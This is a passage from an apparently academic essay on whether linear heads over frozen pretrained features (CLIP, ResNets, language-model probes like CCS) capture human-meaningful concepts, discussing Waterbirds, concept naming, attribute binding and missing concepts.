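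The missing experiment could mostly reuse existing methods. One could train DivDis or ACE from the same pretrained weights with the backbone either updated or frozen, tuning the loss weight separately for each condition. Scoring both heads on held-out mismatched images would show whether freezing produced cleaner concepts or only fewer disagreements.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds often has a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With three seeds per condition, as in most of the experiments above, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so a real effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. A more reliable test would need more seeds. It would also need several backbones, because the results vary so much between them.

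A low bird score with frozen features could come from the features or from the diversification method, so the experiment should include a linear head trained on the same features with correctly labelled target images. If that head classifies birds well on fresh images, a linear head can separate birds using these features, and diversification failed to find one that does. If it also does badly, the features themselves may be at fault.

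## When a feature direction matches a human concept

If a linear head can separate waterbirds from landbirds on fresh images, the frozen features contain a direction for that distinction. The meaning premise requires the converse, that a strong direction of the kind training favours matches something a person would recognise. Showing that concepts have directions does not establish this, because a feature space contains infinitely many directions and most have no matching word.

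### Reading concepts from pretrained features

Linear methods can extract many concepts from networks that were not trained to recognise them. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed this using CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. Moayeri and colleagues took image networks trained without text and fitted a linear layer to each one to predict CLIP's vector for an image from the network's own features. They could then compare these predicted vectors directly with CLIP's vectors for phrases such as "in a tree".

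Self-supervised vision transformers sorted photographs into 17 broad categories this way with 85 per cent accuracy, although they were trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. The networks also recognised colours, textures and simple shapes far better than chance, but most of them did only slightly better than chance on digits.

These results depend on knowing what to look for, since CLIP's text vectors supplied the directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, similarly notes that probes can identify only concepts that researchers have already defined well enough to collect examples. A diversity loss instead produces a direction first, and someone then has to find out whether it matches a concept.

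A concept score read from a model's features may reflect more than the concept it is named after. Moayeri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to score images on 28 attributes such as colours and body parts. The scores detected these attributes decently but imperfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.8. Yet a linear head given only the scores sorted images into ten classes with 93.8 per cent accuracy, almost as well as one given the true attributes (94.5 per cent). The scores therefore probably carry information about the class beyond the named attributes.

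### Captions and convergence

Human descriptions shaped CLIP's features, which is a more specific reason to hope that its feature directions match human concepts. But captions can also link a word to things that often appear alongside what it names. Pictures captioned "gull" often show the sea, so the vector for "gull" can capture the sea as well as the bird.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, classified Waterbirds images by comparing them with CLIP's vectors for the class names, without training a head. Average accuracy was 84.2 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was only 35.2 per cent. Adding backgrounds to the prompts, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest", raised worst-group accuracy to 50.3 per cent. This is some evidence that the direction CLIP assigns to the intended concept's name does not isolate that concept.

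The natural abstractions hypothesis behind ACE predicts that different learners converge on similar abstractions. According to the related platonic representation hypothesis, the internal representations of different networks grow more alike as the networks improve, because they all model the same world. If people are the same kind of learner, strong directions in a good network should be close to human concepts.

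Moayeri and colleagues found evidence for part of this. For many pairs of networks, a linear layer could predict more than 60 per cent of the variance in one network's features from the other's, even when the two had different architectures and training methods. A linear layer can stretch a weak direction into a strong one, so this alone does not show that the networks share their strong directions. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also ranked each network's directions by variance and compared the top 40. Among four CLIP models (two ResNets and two vision transformers), the strongest directions matched almost one to one and in the same order. They also matched well among ResNets, but not among supervised vision transformers.

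The main weakness of this evidence is that the networks may agree because they shared training data, rather than because they learned about the same world. The four CLIP models learned from the same collection of captioned images, and the other networks all learned from ImageNet. Agreement among networks also doesn't imply agreement with people. Networks that all rely on the background will agree with one another, and Benoit and colleagues' consistency tests have shown that new networks can reliably learn labellings that misclassify most birds in the worst group.

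### Naming a random direction

Even a random direction can easily seem to have a meaning. For example, we could pick a random direction in a 768-dimensional space and name it after the closest of 5,000 words, each with its own vector. We measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

If the word vectors are spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between the random direction and any given word has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The highest of 5,000 such values will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, at 0.13. The procedure always returns a name that fits better than the 4,999 alternatives, but that word's direction accounts for only 0.13², or less than 2 per cent, of the random direction's squared length. Expanding the vocabulary to 50,000 words would raise the best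 cosine only to about 0.15.

The name given to a feature direction should therefore be compared with the names the same procedure gives to random directions. Diversified heads need a stricter baseline, because any head that fits the Waterbirds labels must respond to something correlated with them. Its closest word may well be "lake" or "duck" regardless of what it does on the target images. A fairer comparison is with a head trained on the true source labels and arbitrary target labels. If that head receives equally convincing names, the diversified heads' names are not evidence that their disagreement is meaningful.

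A direction's name should also predict how the head responds to new inputs. If a direction is named "lake", adding a lake to a new photograph should change the head's output, and adding an unrelated object should not.

To name directions directly, Moayeri and colleagues took the weight vector for each ImageNet class from three trained networks, mapped it into CLIP's space and had a language model turn it into a single word. Human raters judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. The study reports no comparison with random vectors or with words from other classes, and a rater could accept "water" as relevant to many kinds of duck. These directions were also more likely than most to have names, because training had fitted each one to a human category.

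### Naming what a head has learned

Păduraru and colleagues apply a similar idea to shortcuts, in a method they call BEE. It trains a linear head on frozen features, starting each class's weights at the text vector for the class name. As training proceeds, the weights drift towards whatever else predicts the class. BEE then scores each candidate concept c for class k as

s = wₖ · M(c) − (the lowest value of w · M(c) for any class)

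where wₖ is the trained weight vector for class k and M(c) is the text vector for the concept. The candidates come from automatic captions of the training images. For Waterbirds, the highest-scoring names for "landbird" included forest, bamboo and grass, and those for "waterbird" included lake, boat and lifeguard.

The method discards any candidate related to the classes because it is meant to find shortcuts. It therefore cannot give a bird-related name to a head that follows the bird perfectly, so anyone using it on diversified heads would have to remove this filter. It also chooses how many names to keep by looking for a bend in the ranked scores, without comparing against random directions.

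Păduraru and colleagues tested some of BEE's names on new images. On ImageNet, BEE had linked firemen to the class "fire truck". They generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl, all of which the classifier recognised, and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier got only 5.3 per cent of the pictures with firemen right and labelled 93.4 per cent "fire truck". A more crowded picture would not by itself explain such a specific error. The other two examples are less clear-cut. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog cut accuracy from 99.8 to 10.6 per cent, but only 37.2 per cent of the answers were "American lobster", the expected error. All three examples were selected, so they do not show how often BEE's names would pass such a test.

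In another experiment, closer to the proposal, they removed every exception to the correlation from three datasets and trained linear heads on frozen features. They then added a penalty that made the weights of all classes equally similar to each concept BEE had identified, so that a concept such as "lake" could no longer shift predictions toward either class. As a control, they applied the same penalty to random concepts from the filtered list.

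| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Online comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

On Waterbirds, the random concepts account for 3.4 points of the 14.7-point gain. The remaining 11.3 points are good evidence that BEE had named directions the head was using. The control may even have been too strong, because its random concepts came from captions of the same pictures and could include a few backgrounds. But on CelebA, removing the directions BEE named hardly helped, even though the names included "man" and "actor", which sound like the dataset's well-known gender shortcut. A plausible name was therefore not enough to show that removing a direction would fix the head.

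### Predicting a head from its features

A head can also be hard to understand because it combines too many features, even if each of them means something. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of pretrained networks fixed and replaced the final linear layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero. They used a penalty called the elastic net:

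penalty = λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σ wⱼ² + α · Σ |wⱼ| ]

The squared term is ordinary weight decay. It presses hard on large weights but hardly at all on small ones, so it leaves many small weights in place. The absolute-value term presses equally hard on weights of any size and drives the least useful to zero. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sparse layer lost little accuracy, and a handful of features explained most of its behaviour:

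| Final layer | All features | Ten heaviest features per class | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the ordinary layer, someone who studied only the ten heaviest features would miss much of what the layer does.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the network's outputs. For each of 100 classes, they showed crowd workers five features that the layer used, along with their weights. Each feature was shown as a synthetic picture that strongly activates it. Without knowing the class, the workers had to pick which of three photographs the network would rate highest for it. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time with a sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with an ordinary layer, barely above the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. With the sparse layer, they were still right 57.3 per cent of the time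 when the correct photograph was of a different class, so they were predicting the network and not just recognising the object.

Both layers used the same network, so the difference doesn't show that the sparse layer's features are more meaningful. Five features are a reasonable sample of the 39 that the sparse layer used per class on average, but they are too few to represent a layer that uses all 2,048. The result still matters for the proposal because a linear head with ordinary weight decay would also be dense, and a person who looked at its main features might predict it no better than the workers predicted the dense layer.

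The study leaves the role of strong directions open because Wong and colleagues rescaled every feature to the same variance before fitting the layer, which removed any advantage a feature had from varying more. They also ran the human study on a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, because pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to interpret. People may understand fewer of the features in other backbones.

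A further experiment included the kind of baseline that the thought experiment calls for. It used misclassified images where setting a single feature to zero would correct the error. Workers were shown a picture of that feature, but neither label, and said it matched the image in 70.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.6 per cent for a randomly chosen feature.

### Splitting a prediction into concepts

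Sparse layers explain a head through the network's own features. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, start from a list of several thousand phrases instead. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix A with one column per phrase and multiplies both the image vector and the class vector by it. This gives two lists of concept activations, c for the image and c′ for the class. The class score is

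score = Σ cⱼ · c′ⱼ

so each phrase j contributes cⱼ · c′ⱼ to the prediction. On a hundred ImageNet classes, EZPC was nearly as accurate as CLIP itself (68.2 against 69.3 per cent, averaged over classes used in training and new ones).

Ozdemir and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction, since the contributions add up to the score. But different sets of contributions can add up to the same score. For example, if two phrases have activations (3, 1) for the image and (1, 2) for the class, they contribute 3 and 2. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the contributions to 6 and −1, but the total is still 5. Applying the same rotation to every image and class leaves every prediction unchanged. A matrix could therefore reproduce CLIP's predictions exactly while attaching every contribution to the wrong phrase.

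EZPC guards against this with a loss that keeps each column of A close to the text vector of its phrase. A weight, λ, sets the importance of reproducing CLIP's predictions relative to this loss. Increasing λ from 1 to 100 raised accuracy to 69.2 per cent but made the names worse. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the top phrases at λ = 1 included "a vibrant blue color" and "a small songbird". At λ = 100, the top phrase was "a whiptail lizard", and "a radiator cap" came fourth.

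Some names were odd even at Ozdemir and colleagues' preferred settings. The leading phrases for the cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs). Those for a picture of the sea included "a hammock", which people might associate with the seaside but could not see in the image. In a test of location, the phrase "a blue-gray body" was most active on the bird in 96.7 per cent of indigo bunting images, compared with 1.7 per cent for "a red face". The test covers one species and two phrases, and does not show how a random phrase would score.

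### Nameable, used and intended

Whether a direction has a name, whether a head uses it and whether it is the concept that people wanted are separate matters.

| Direction and head | Has a name | Head uses it | Is the intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, in a head that follows the background | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bird, in a head that follows the background | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many small weights, in a head that fits arbitrary target labels | No | Yes | No |
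| Bird, in a head that follows the bird | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a linear head has weights w, moving an image's features a distance t along a unit-length direction u changes the score by t · (w · u), so w · u is a simple measure of how much the head uses u. In practice, the effect also depends on how much real images vary along u, and comparing the weights with words leaves out this variation.

Such a comparison can be badly misleading in the simplified version of Waterbirds, where the background shifts the features by 5 and the bird by 1. A head that takes half its score from each cue needs a weight of only 0.1 on the background but 0.5 on the bird, so its weight vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the bird direction and 0.20 with the background direction. The name "bird" would easily beat any random baseline, but the head does not reliably follow the bird on mismatched images, because the background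 contributes equally to its score. Whitening could produce this same even mixture under complete correlation. Catching the error would require measuring each cue's contribution to the score or testing the name on fresh mismatched images.

Wong and colleagues ran such a check on a classifier of toxic comments that others had retrained to stop treating mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer's features suggested that the classifier now treated those words as signs of harmlessness. To confirm this, they added the word "christianity" to comments that the classifier had correctly called toxic. This flipped 74.4 per cent of its answers with the sparse layer and 62.2 per cent with the original dense layer. The problem had been much harder to see in the dense layer's features.

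### Prominent features that are not the intended ones

Some of the most direct evidence on what strong directions represent comes from language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which trains a linear probe on a model's frozen features to find out what the model takes to be true. It uses no labels. For each yes-or-no question, it feeds the model one text that answers "yes", x⁺, and one that answers "no", x⁻. The probe gives each a probability of being true, and training minimises

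[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes the probe to be confident. The method assumes that few features other than truth are this consistent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this claim does not support the loss. If h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, even by coin flips, and the probe outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻, then both terms of the loss are zero. Every such rule therefore minimizes the loss as well as the truth does.

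A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. If a probe gives a question the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, replacing each with one minus its value gives 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the probe's answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term drops from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss is slightly biased towards low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem for a symmetrical version of the loss that removes this bias. With that version, one can make the replacement on any set of questions without changing the loss, and so turn any probe into one that gives arbitrary answers.

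Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show that a linear probe can represent every such rule, or that training would find it. That depends on the constraint and salience premises, and their experiments bear mainly on salience. In the simplest experiment, the model Chinchilla-70B was given film reviews, and the probe was meant to detect whether each was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Two simpler methods, one that takes the direction of greatest variance (PCA) and one that groups the features into two clusters, now separated the prompts by the added word. CCS did the same on many of its 50 random starts, often perfectly.

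Similarly, when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic in the worked examples but always gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers on new texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. Wording mattered even without a planted distraction. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret them literally.

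CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the consistency loss contributes little and that both methods mainly find the direction of greatest variance.

These experiments are substantial evidence against equating a strong direction with the intended concept. They are weaker evidence against the meaning premise, because anyone could learn to tell "Banana" from "Shed" or to report Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues planted those features and tested for them specifically, so their study was much better suited to finding recognisable distractions than unrecognisable ones. It is unclear what the CCS probes learned from initialisations where they tracked neither the review's sentiment nor the added word.

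The probe may not even detect Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might only detect whether either "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt, once from Alice and once in the answer. Both explanations fit every prompt in the experiment. New prompts in which Alice expressed her view in other words would distinguish them.

One response to such results is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so we could list them all and pick the right one. This is essentially the hope behind diversification. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because representing what many different groups and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

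In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on less artificial data, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset consists of public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. The researchers prompted the model for one or the other, and most methods picked up political leaning either way. On online comments, most methods similarly favoured toxicity over other features. Here too, the strong directions matched concepts people recognise, though the datasets could reveal only the concepts that someone had labelled.

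Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies that resemble diversification. One combined several unsupervised predictors in the hope that at least one would follow the right concept, and the other added labels from an easier task. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

Even with labels, the problem remains if two concepts fit them equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work on probes trained only in contexts where a language model answers truthfully. In those contexts, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" always coincide, as bird and background do in fully correlated Waterbirds. When the model then answered untruthfully, probes on its middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the output instead. The choice of layer for the frozen features can therefore favour one concept over the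 other before any diversity loss is applied.

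## When the pretrained model lacks the needed concept

The coverage premise requires some permitted head to produce the intended labelling from the frozen features. The premise fails if the features do not contain the concept or if the head is too simple to extract it. Even if a suitable head exists, the concept may be so faint in the features that training finds something else. These three cases need different names because they call for different responses:

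- A concept is absent if the features do not distinguish the images that it distinguishes.
- It is unreadable if the features determine it but no permitted head can compute it.
- It is weak if a permitted head can compute it, but only with weights so large that training favours another rule.

### Absent, unreadable and weak concepts

Suppose a backbone gives many images the same feature vector z. A head must give all of them the same label, so it does best by choosing the label that is more common among them. Let p(z) be the share of images with features z, and η(z) the share of those images that belong to the positive class. The accuracy of any head is then at most

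Σ p(z) · max( η(z), 1 − η(z) )

This limit holds for heads of any size, and adding more heads or target images doesn't raise it. No diversity loss can raise it either, because the loss is computed from the heads' outputs, which depend on an image only through the frozen features z. The loss can change which function of z a head computes, but it can't add information that z lacks.

Feature vectors rarely match exactly, so in practice a concept is absent if the differences between them have no consistent relation to it. A head might still memorise the right labels for its training images, but on new images it would do no better than the limit.

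Whether two dogs in a photograph face the same way can be an unreadable concept. The pretrained model might have one feature for the direction the left-hand dog faces and another for the right-hand dog. Together, these features determine whether the directions match. But when the four combinations are plotted as the corners of a square, the two matching cases are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear head can therefore label at most three of the four combinations correctly. A head with a small hidden layer can label all four.

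The simplified version of Waterbirds can illustrate a weak concept if the bird's effect on the features is reduced. When the bird shifted the features by 1, a head that used the bird had a weight penalty of 1, and one that used the background and memorised 600 mismatched images had a penalty of 6.04. If the bird shifted the features by s instead, using it would carry a penalty of 1/s², so memorising would have the smaller penalty once s fell below about 0.4. A head trained on correct labels could still detect the bird at that strength if there were little noise in the bird's direction. *Freeze then Train* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in retraining a network's last layer, where a concept that makes up a small part of the features is hard to amplify.

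Heads trained on correct labels for the intended concept can distinguish the three cases, given enough labels:

| Concept in the features | Linear head, correct labels | Larger head, correct labels | Diversified linear heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | Fail |
| Unreadable by a linear head | Fails | Succeeds | Fail |
| Weak | Succeeds | Succeeds | May fail |

### Images with nearly identical CLIP features

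If a backbone gives nearly the same features to two clearly different photographs, it may have lost whatever distinguishes them. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, used this idea to look for gaps in CLIP. They compared it with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, and searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They inspected such pairs by hand and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly.

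The questions covered nine kinds of visual detail, including orientation, number, viewpoint and colour. Tong and colleagues built a second benchmark to test CLIP-style models directly, with fifteen pairs of images for each kind of detail. For each pair, the model had to match two captions to the two images and scored only if both matches were right, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | All nine kinds | Orientation | Colour |
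|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.4 billion | 75.5% | 19.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.9 billion | 82.0% | 37.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| DFN | 1.0 billion | 83.4% | 39.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| EVA02 | 5.0 billion | 82.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data helped with only two of the nine kinds, colour and the state of an object. This may be slightly too strong, since SigLIP and DFN both scored 53.3 per cent on viewpoint, while this CLIP model scored 13.3 per cent. With fifteen pairs per kind, each pair counts for 6.7 points, and the score of a model that guessed would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Because the benchmark came from a search for CLIP's failures, it shows what these models can miss but not how often they miss it.

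A model can score low even if its features contain the detail. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.95 leaves a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. A linear head with a weight norm of 29 could give two such images opposite labels with 99 per cent confidence. Similarity scores cannot show whether the remaining difference consistently follows a detail such as orientation. The benchmark also compares images with captions, so a model can fail because its text vectors are poor or because its image and text vectors are poorly aligned.

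Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that much of the missing detail is still in CLIP's image encoder. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about images using the outputs of the same frozen encoder. On Tong and colleagues' matching benchmark, CLIP scored 20.7 per cent and LLaVA 49.6. The gap was much larger on What'sUp, a set of photographs showing one object in different positions relative to another. On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP matched both images correctly 1.9 per cent of the time and LLaVA 93.2 per cent.

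The encoder produces one overall vector for the image, which CLIP compares with captions, and 576 vectors for small patches, which LLaVA receives. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA that received only the overall vector, it scored 8.7 per cent on the same left-right pairs, compared with 68.9 per cent for a similarly trained version that received the patch vectors. The patch vectors therefore contain left-right position, but the overall vector may not, since even a large language model could not extract it. A linear head trained on left and right labels would test this more directly, because LLaVA also had to learn many other tasks.

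Another experiment, by Li and colleagues, may help explain why a single overall vector falls short. They converted LLaVA into an encoder that, like CLIP, represents each image by one vector. It matched 95.1 per cent of the left-right pairs when its prompt included a question about the objects' position, and none without the question. The proposed frozen backbone resembles the version without the question, since it gives an image the same vector whatever concept the heads need to learn.

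*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks also sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Whether the frozen features include the needed concept therefore depends on which layers they come from, as well as on the backbone.

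The encoders in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not have the same gaps. For example, *un²CLIP* (2025) modifies CLIP to capture more visual detail and gives examples of pairs from Tong and colleagues' benchmark that the modified encoder matches correctly but the original does not.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A picture of a red car and a black ball contains the same objects and colours as one of a black car and a red ball. Telling the two pictures apart requires attribute binding, which means linking each property to the right object. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that a CLIP-style feature space cannot do this if it also represents objects well.

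First, the vector for a picture of a car and a ball should be similar to the vectors for each object and dissimilar to those for other objects. Kang and colleagues turn this into a maximisation problem, whose solution points in the same direction as the sum of the two object vectors. Second, a red car should still be similar to other cars but closer than they are to the word "red". Its vector is therefore mostly the car vector plus a small multiple of the text vector for "red":

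i(red car) = (1 − δ) · i(car) + p · t(red)

Here i is the image vector, t the text vector, δ a small number and p the size of the colour's contribution. Third, adding the vectors for a red car and a black ball gives, apart from overall scale,

(1 − δ) · [ i(car) + i(ball) ] + p · t(red) + q · t(black)

where q is the contribution of black. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, as long as each colour contributes equally to either object. If the argument is right, binding is absent from the features. Kang and colleagues accordingly conclude that neither fine-tuning CLIP nor learning a new score from its overall vectors would solve the problem.

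The argument is weakest at its first step. To represent objects correctly, the vector for a picture of a car and a ball only has to be more similar to "car" than to things the picture does not show. The sum of the object vectors easily meets this condition, and so do vectors slightly to either side of it. A small, consistent displacement could therefore record which colour belongs to which object. *Is CLIP ideal?* reports simulations in its supplement in which the two pairings still have a cosine of about 1 after random noise is added to the vectors. Because the noise is random, this result does not rule out a consistent difference that a linear head could amplify. The argument gives a reason to expect binding to be weak in CLIP's features, but it does not prove that binding is absent.

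Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with linear heads on frozen CLIP image vectors. For each kind of object, a head had to identify that object's attribute in computer-generated scenes with two objects. The test scenes used combinations of object and attribute that did not occur in training. The table compares these heads with CLIP's ability to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped:

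| Test | Simple shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the caption, ordinary CLIP | 58% | 50% |
| Choosing the caption after a linear change to the text vectors | 95% | 94% |
| Linear head on frozen image vectors | 96% | 95% |
| Linear head on vectors from an encoder fine-tuned for the task | 99% | 100% |

A head that detected both colours in a picture, but not which object had which, could be right half the time, so the 12 per cent expected from guessing among the eight possible attributes is too low a baseline. A better comparison is an encoder that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to register colours without linking them to objects. Linear heads on its image vectors reached 66 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for CLIP. So, at least in these scenes, CLIP's overall image vector encodes binding, and a linear head can read it.

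The result in the second row contradicts the claim that re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot help. The method applies just one matrix to the text vectors and keeps both encoders frozen. The gains on real photographs were smaller. On a benchmark where the wrong captions are the right ones with words swapped, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 per cent.

Binding information may still be too weak for diversified heads to find. The linear heads' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent with two objects to around 60 per cent with many. Kang and colleagues similarly report in their supplement that the more objects an image contains, the less similar its vector is to the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the image's vector was about as similar to those labels as the vector of a random-noise image was. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained their heads on the correct labels. Diversified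 heads could instead use any other feature that fits the source labels, and no experiment has tested whether any of them would use binding.

For a head on the overall vector, colour binding seems to be readable but perhaps weak, while left-right position seems to be absent or at least very hard to read. In their supplement, Kang and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to score matches from the overall image and text vectors. It scored 25.4 per cent on What'sUp, where guessing scores 25. A small network given the similarities between individual patches and words reached 62.6 per cent with the same synthetic training data. This agrees with the results from LLaVA.

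### When the features already contain the concept

The evidence from Waterbirds is much more favourable. In many cases, the features contain the intended concept even though the classifier's predictions depend on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

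| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained on data where bird type and background were completely correlated did badly on ordinary images, but when the backgrounds were removed, it classified birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The bird already affected the first network's output, but the background usually had a larger effect.

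Deep Feature Reweighting, the method that DivDis outperformed when target labels were scarce, corrects this imbalance by retraining the head on held-out images where bird and background are uncorrelated. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to measure how well features represent the intended concept. On the original Waterbirds data, retraining the head raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8 to 91.1 per cent. Group DRO scored 90.6 per cent before retraining and 90.0 after. Across the datasets tested, Group DRO and similar methods gained most of their advantage from how the head weighted the features and did little to improve the features themselves.

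A linear head could read the concept in each of these cases. But retraining relies on information that diversification is meant to do without. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that retraining needs a small dataset with equal numbers from each group, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The success of retraining shows that a suitable linear head exists, but not that a diversity loss would find it.

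The backbones in these experiments were also trained on each dataset, whereas the proposal freezes the backbone before any such training. This difference may not matter much for Waterbirds. Training on the fully correlated images did not favor bird features over background features, so the network's good bird features probably come largely from ImageNet, which has many bird categories.

Without pretraining, a network may fail to learn a concept well if another feature predicts the label in every training example. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, both of which always predicted the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit and had 0 per cent accuracy in the worst group. A new linear head could still classify the bottom image with high accuracy when it showed a 7 or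 9, or a coat or dress, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the top digit predicted only 99 per cent of the training labels, a linear head could tell cars from trucks too.

*Freeze then Train* offers a similar theoretical condition. Ordinary training learns the intended concept only if the concept predicts the labels with much less noise than the shortcut does. This condition fails when the concept and the shortcut are completely correlated, because both then predict the labels equally well.

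Pretraining also helps less when the new images look different from the pretraining images. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected feature quality, and their best network reached 97 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. But they warn that chest X-rays and satellite images do not resemble ImageNet's photographs, so networks have to learn the relevant features from the new data, which a frozen backbone cannot do.

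### A hypothetical chest X-ray case

Suppose a hospital wants to detect collapsed lungs. In its labelled X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain and no other patient does. The labels therefore fit both "collapsed lung" and "chest drain". The frozen backbone encodes the drain, but the collapsed lung leaves no consistent trace in its features. The 2,000 unlabelled target X-rays include untreated patients, as well as patients whose lungs have re-expanded but who still have a drain:

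| Target patients | Number | X-rays taken at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| No collapse, no drain | 1,400 | 175 |
| No collapse, drain | 200 | 100 |
| Collapse, drain | 200 | 100 |
| Collapse, no drain | 200 | 25 |

If the drain is the only relevant feature, every head that fits the source labels must base its predictions on it, so the heads agree on all 2,000 images. They can all be very confident, yet they label every untreated collapse as healthy. By the formula for the accuracy limit, no head using such features can be right on more than (200 + 1,400) / 2,000, or 80 per cent, of the images. A head that labelled every patient healthy would also reach 80 per cent.

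The diversity loss stays high in this case, but it would also stay high if drains and collapsed lungs always occurred together in the target data, leaving nothing to separate. A high loss is therefore not a reliable sign that the concept is missing. Increasing the weight on disagreement might only push the heads towards inversion or memorised noise.

Now suppose the features also encode whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside, perhaps through the patient's posture. If every drained patient in the source data had a bedside X-ray and no other patient did, this cue fits the labels too. One head can follow the drain and another the bedside cue, which stands in for the missing concept. Their outputs on the target data have exactly the same pattern as those of a correct pair:

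| Outputs of the two heads | Drain and bedside | Drain and collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 200 | 200 |
| Only the drain head positive | 200 | 200 |
| Only the other head positive | 200 | 200 |
| Both negative | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Both pairs disagree on 20 per cent of the images and have the same mutual information, about 0.06. If the heads were equally confident, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE would all give the two pairs the same diversity loss. The disagreement is also meaningful by the definition used so far, because a person could easily recognise both distinctions. A low loss and an understandable disagreement therefore do not show that the backbone covers the intended concept.

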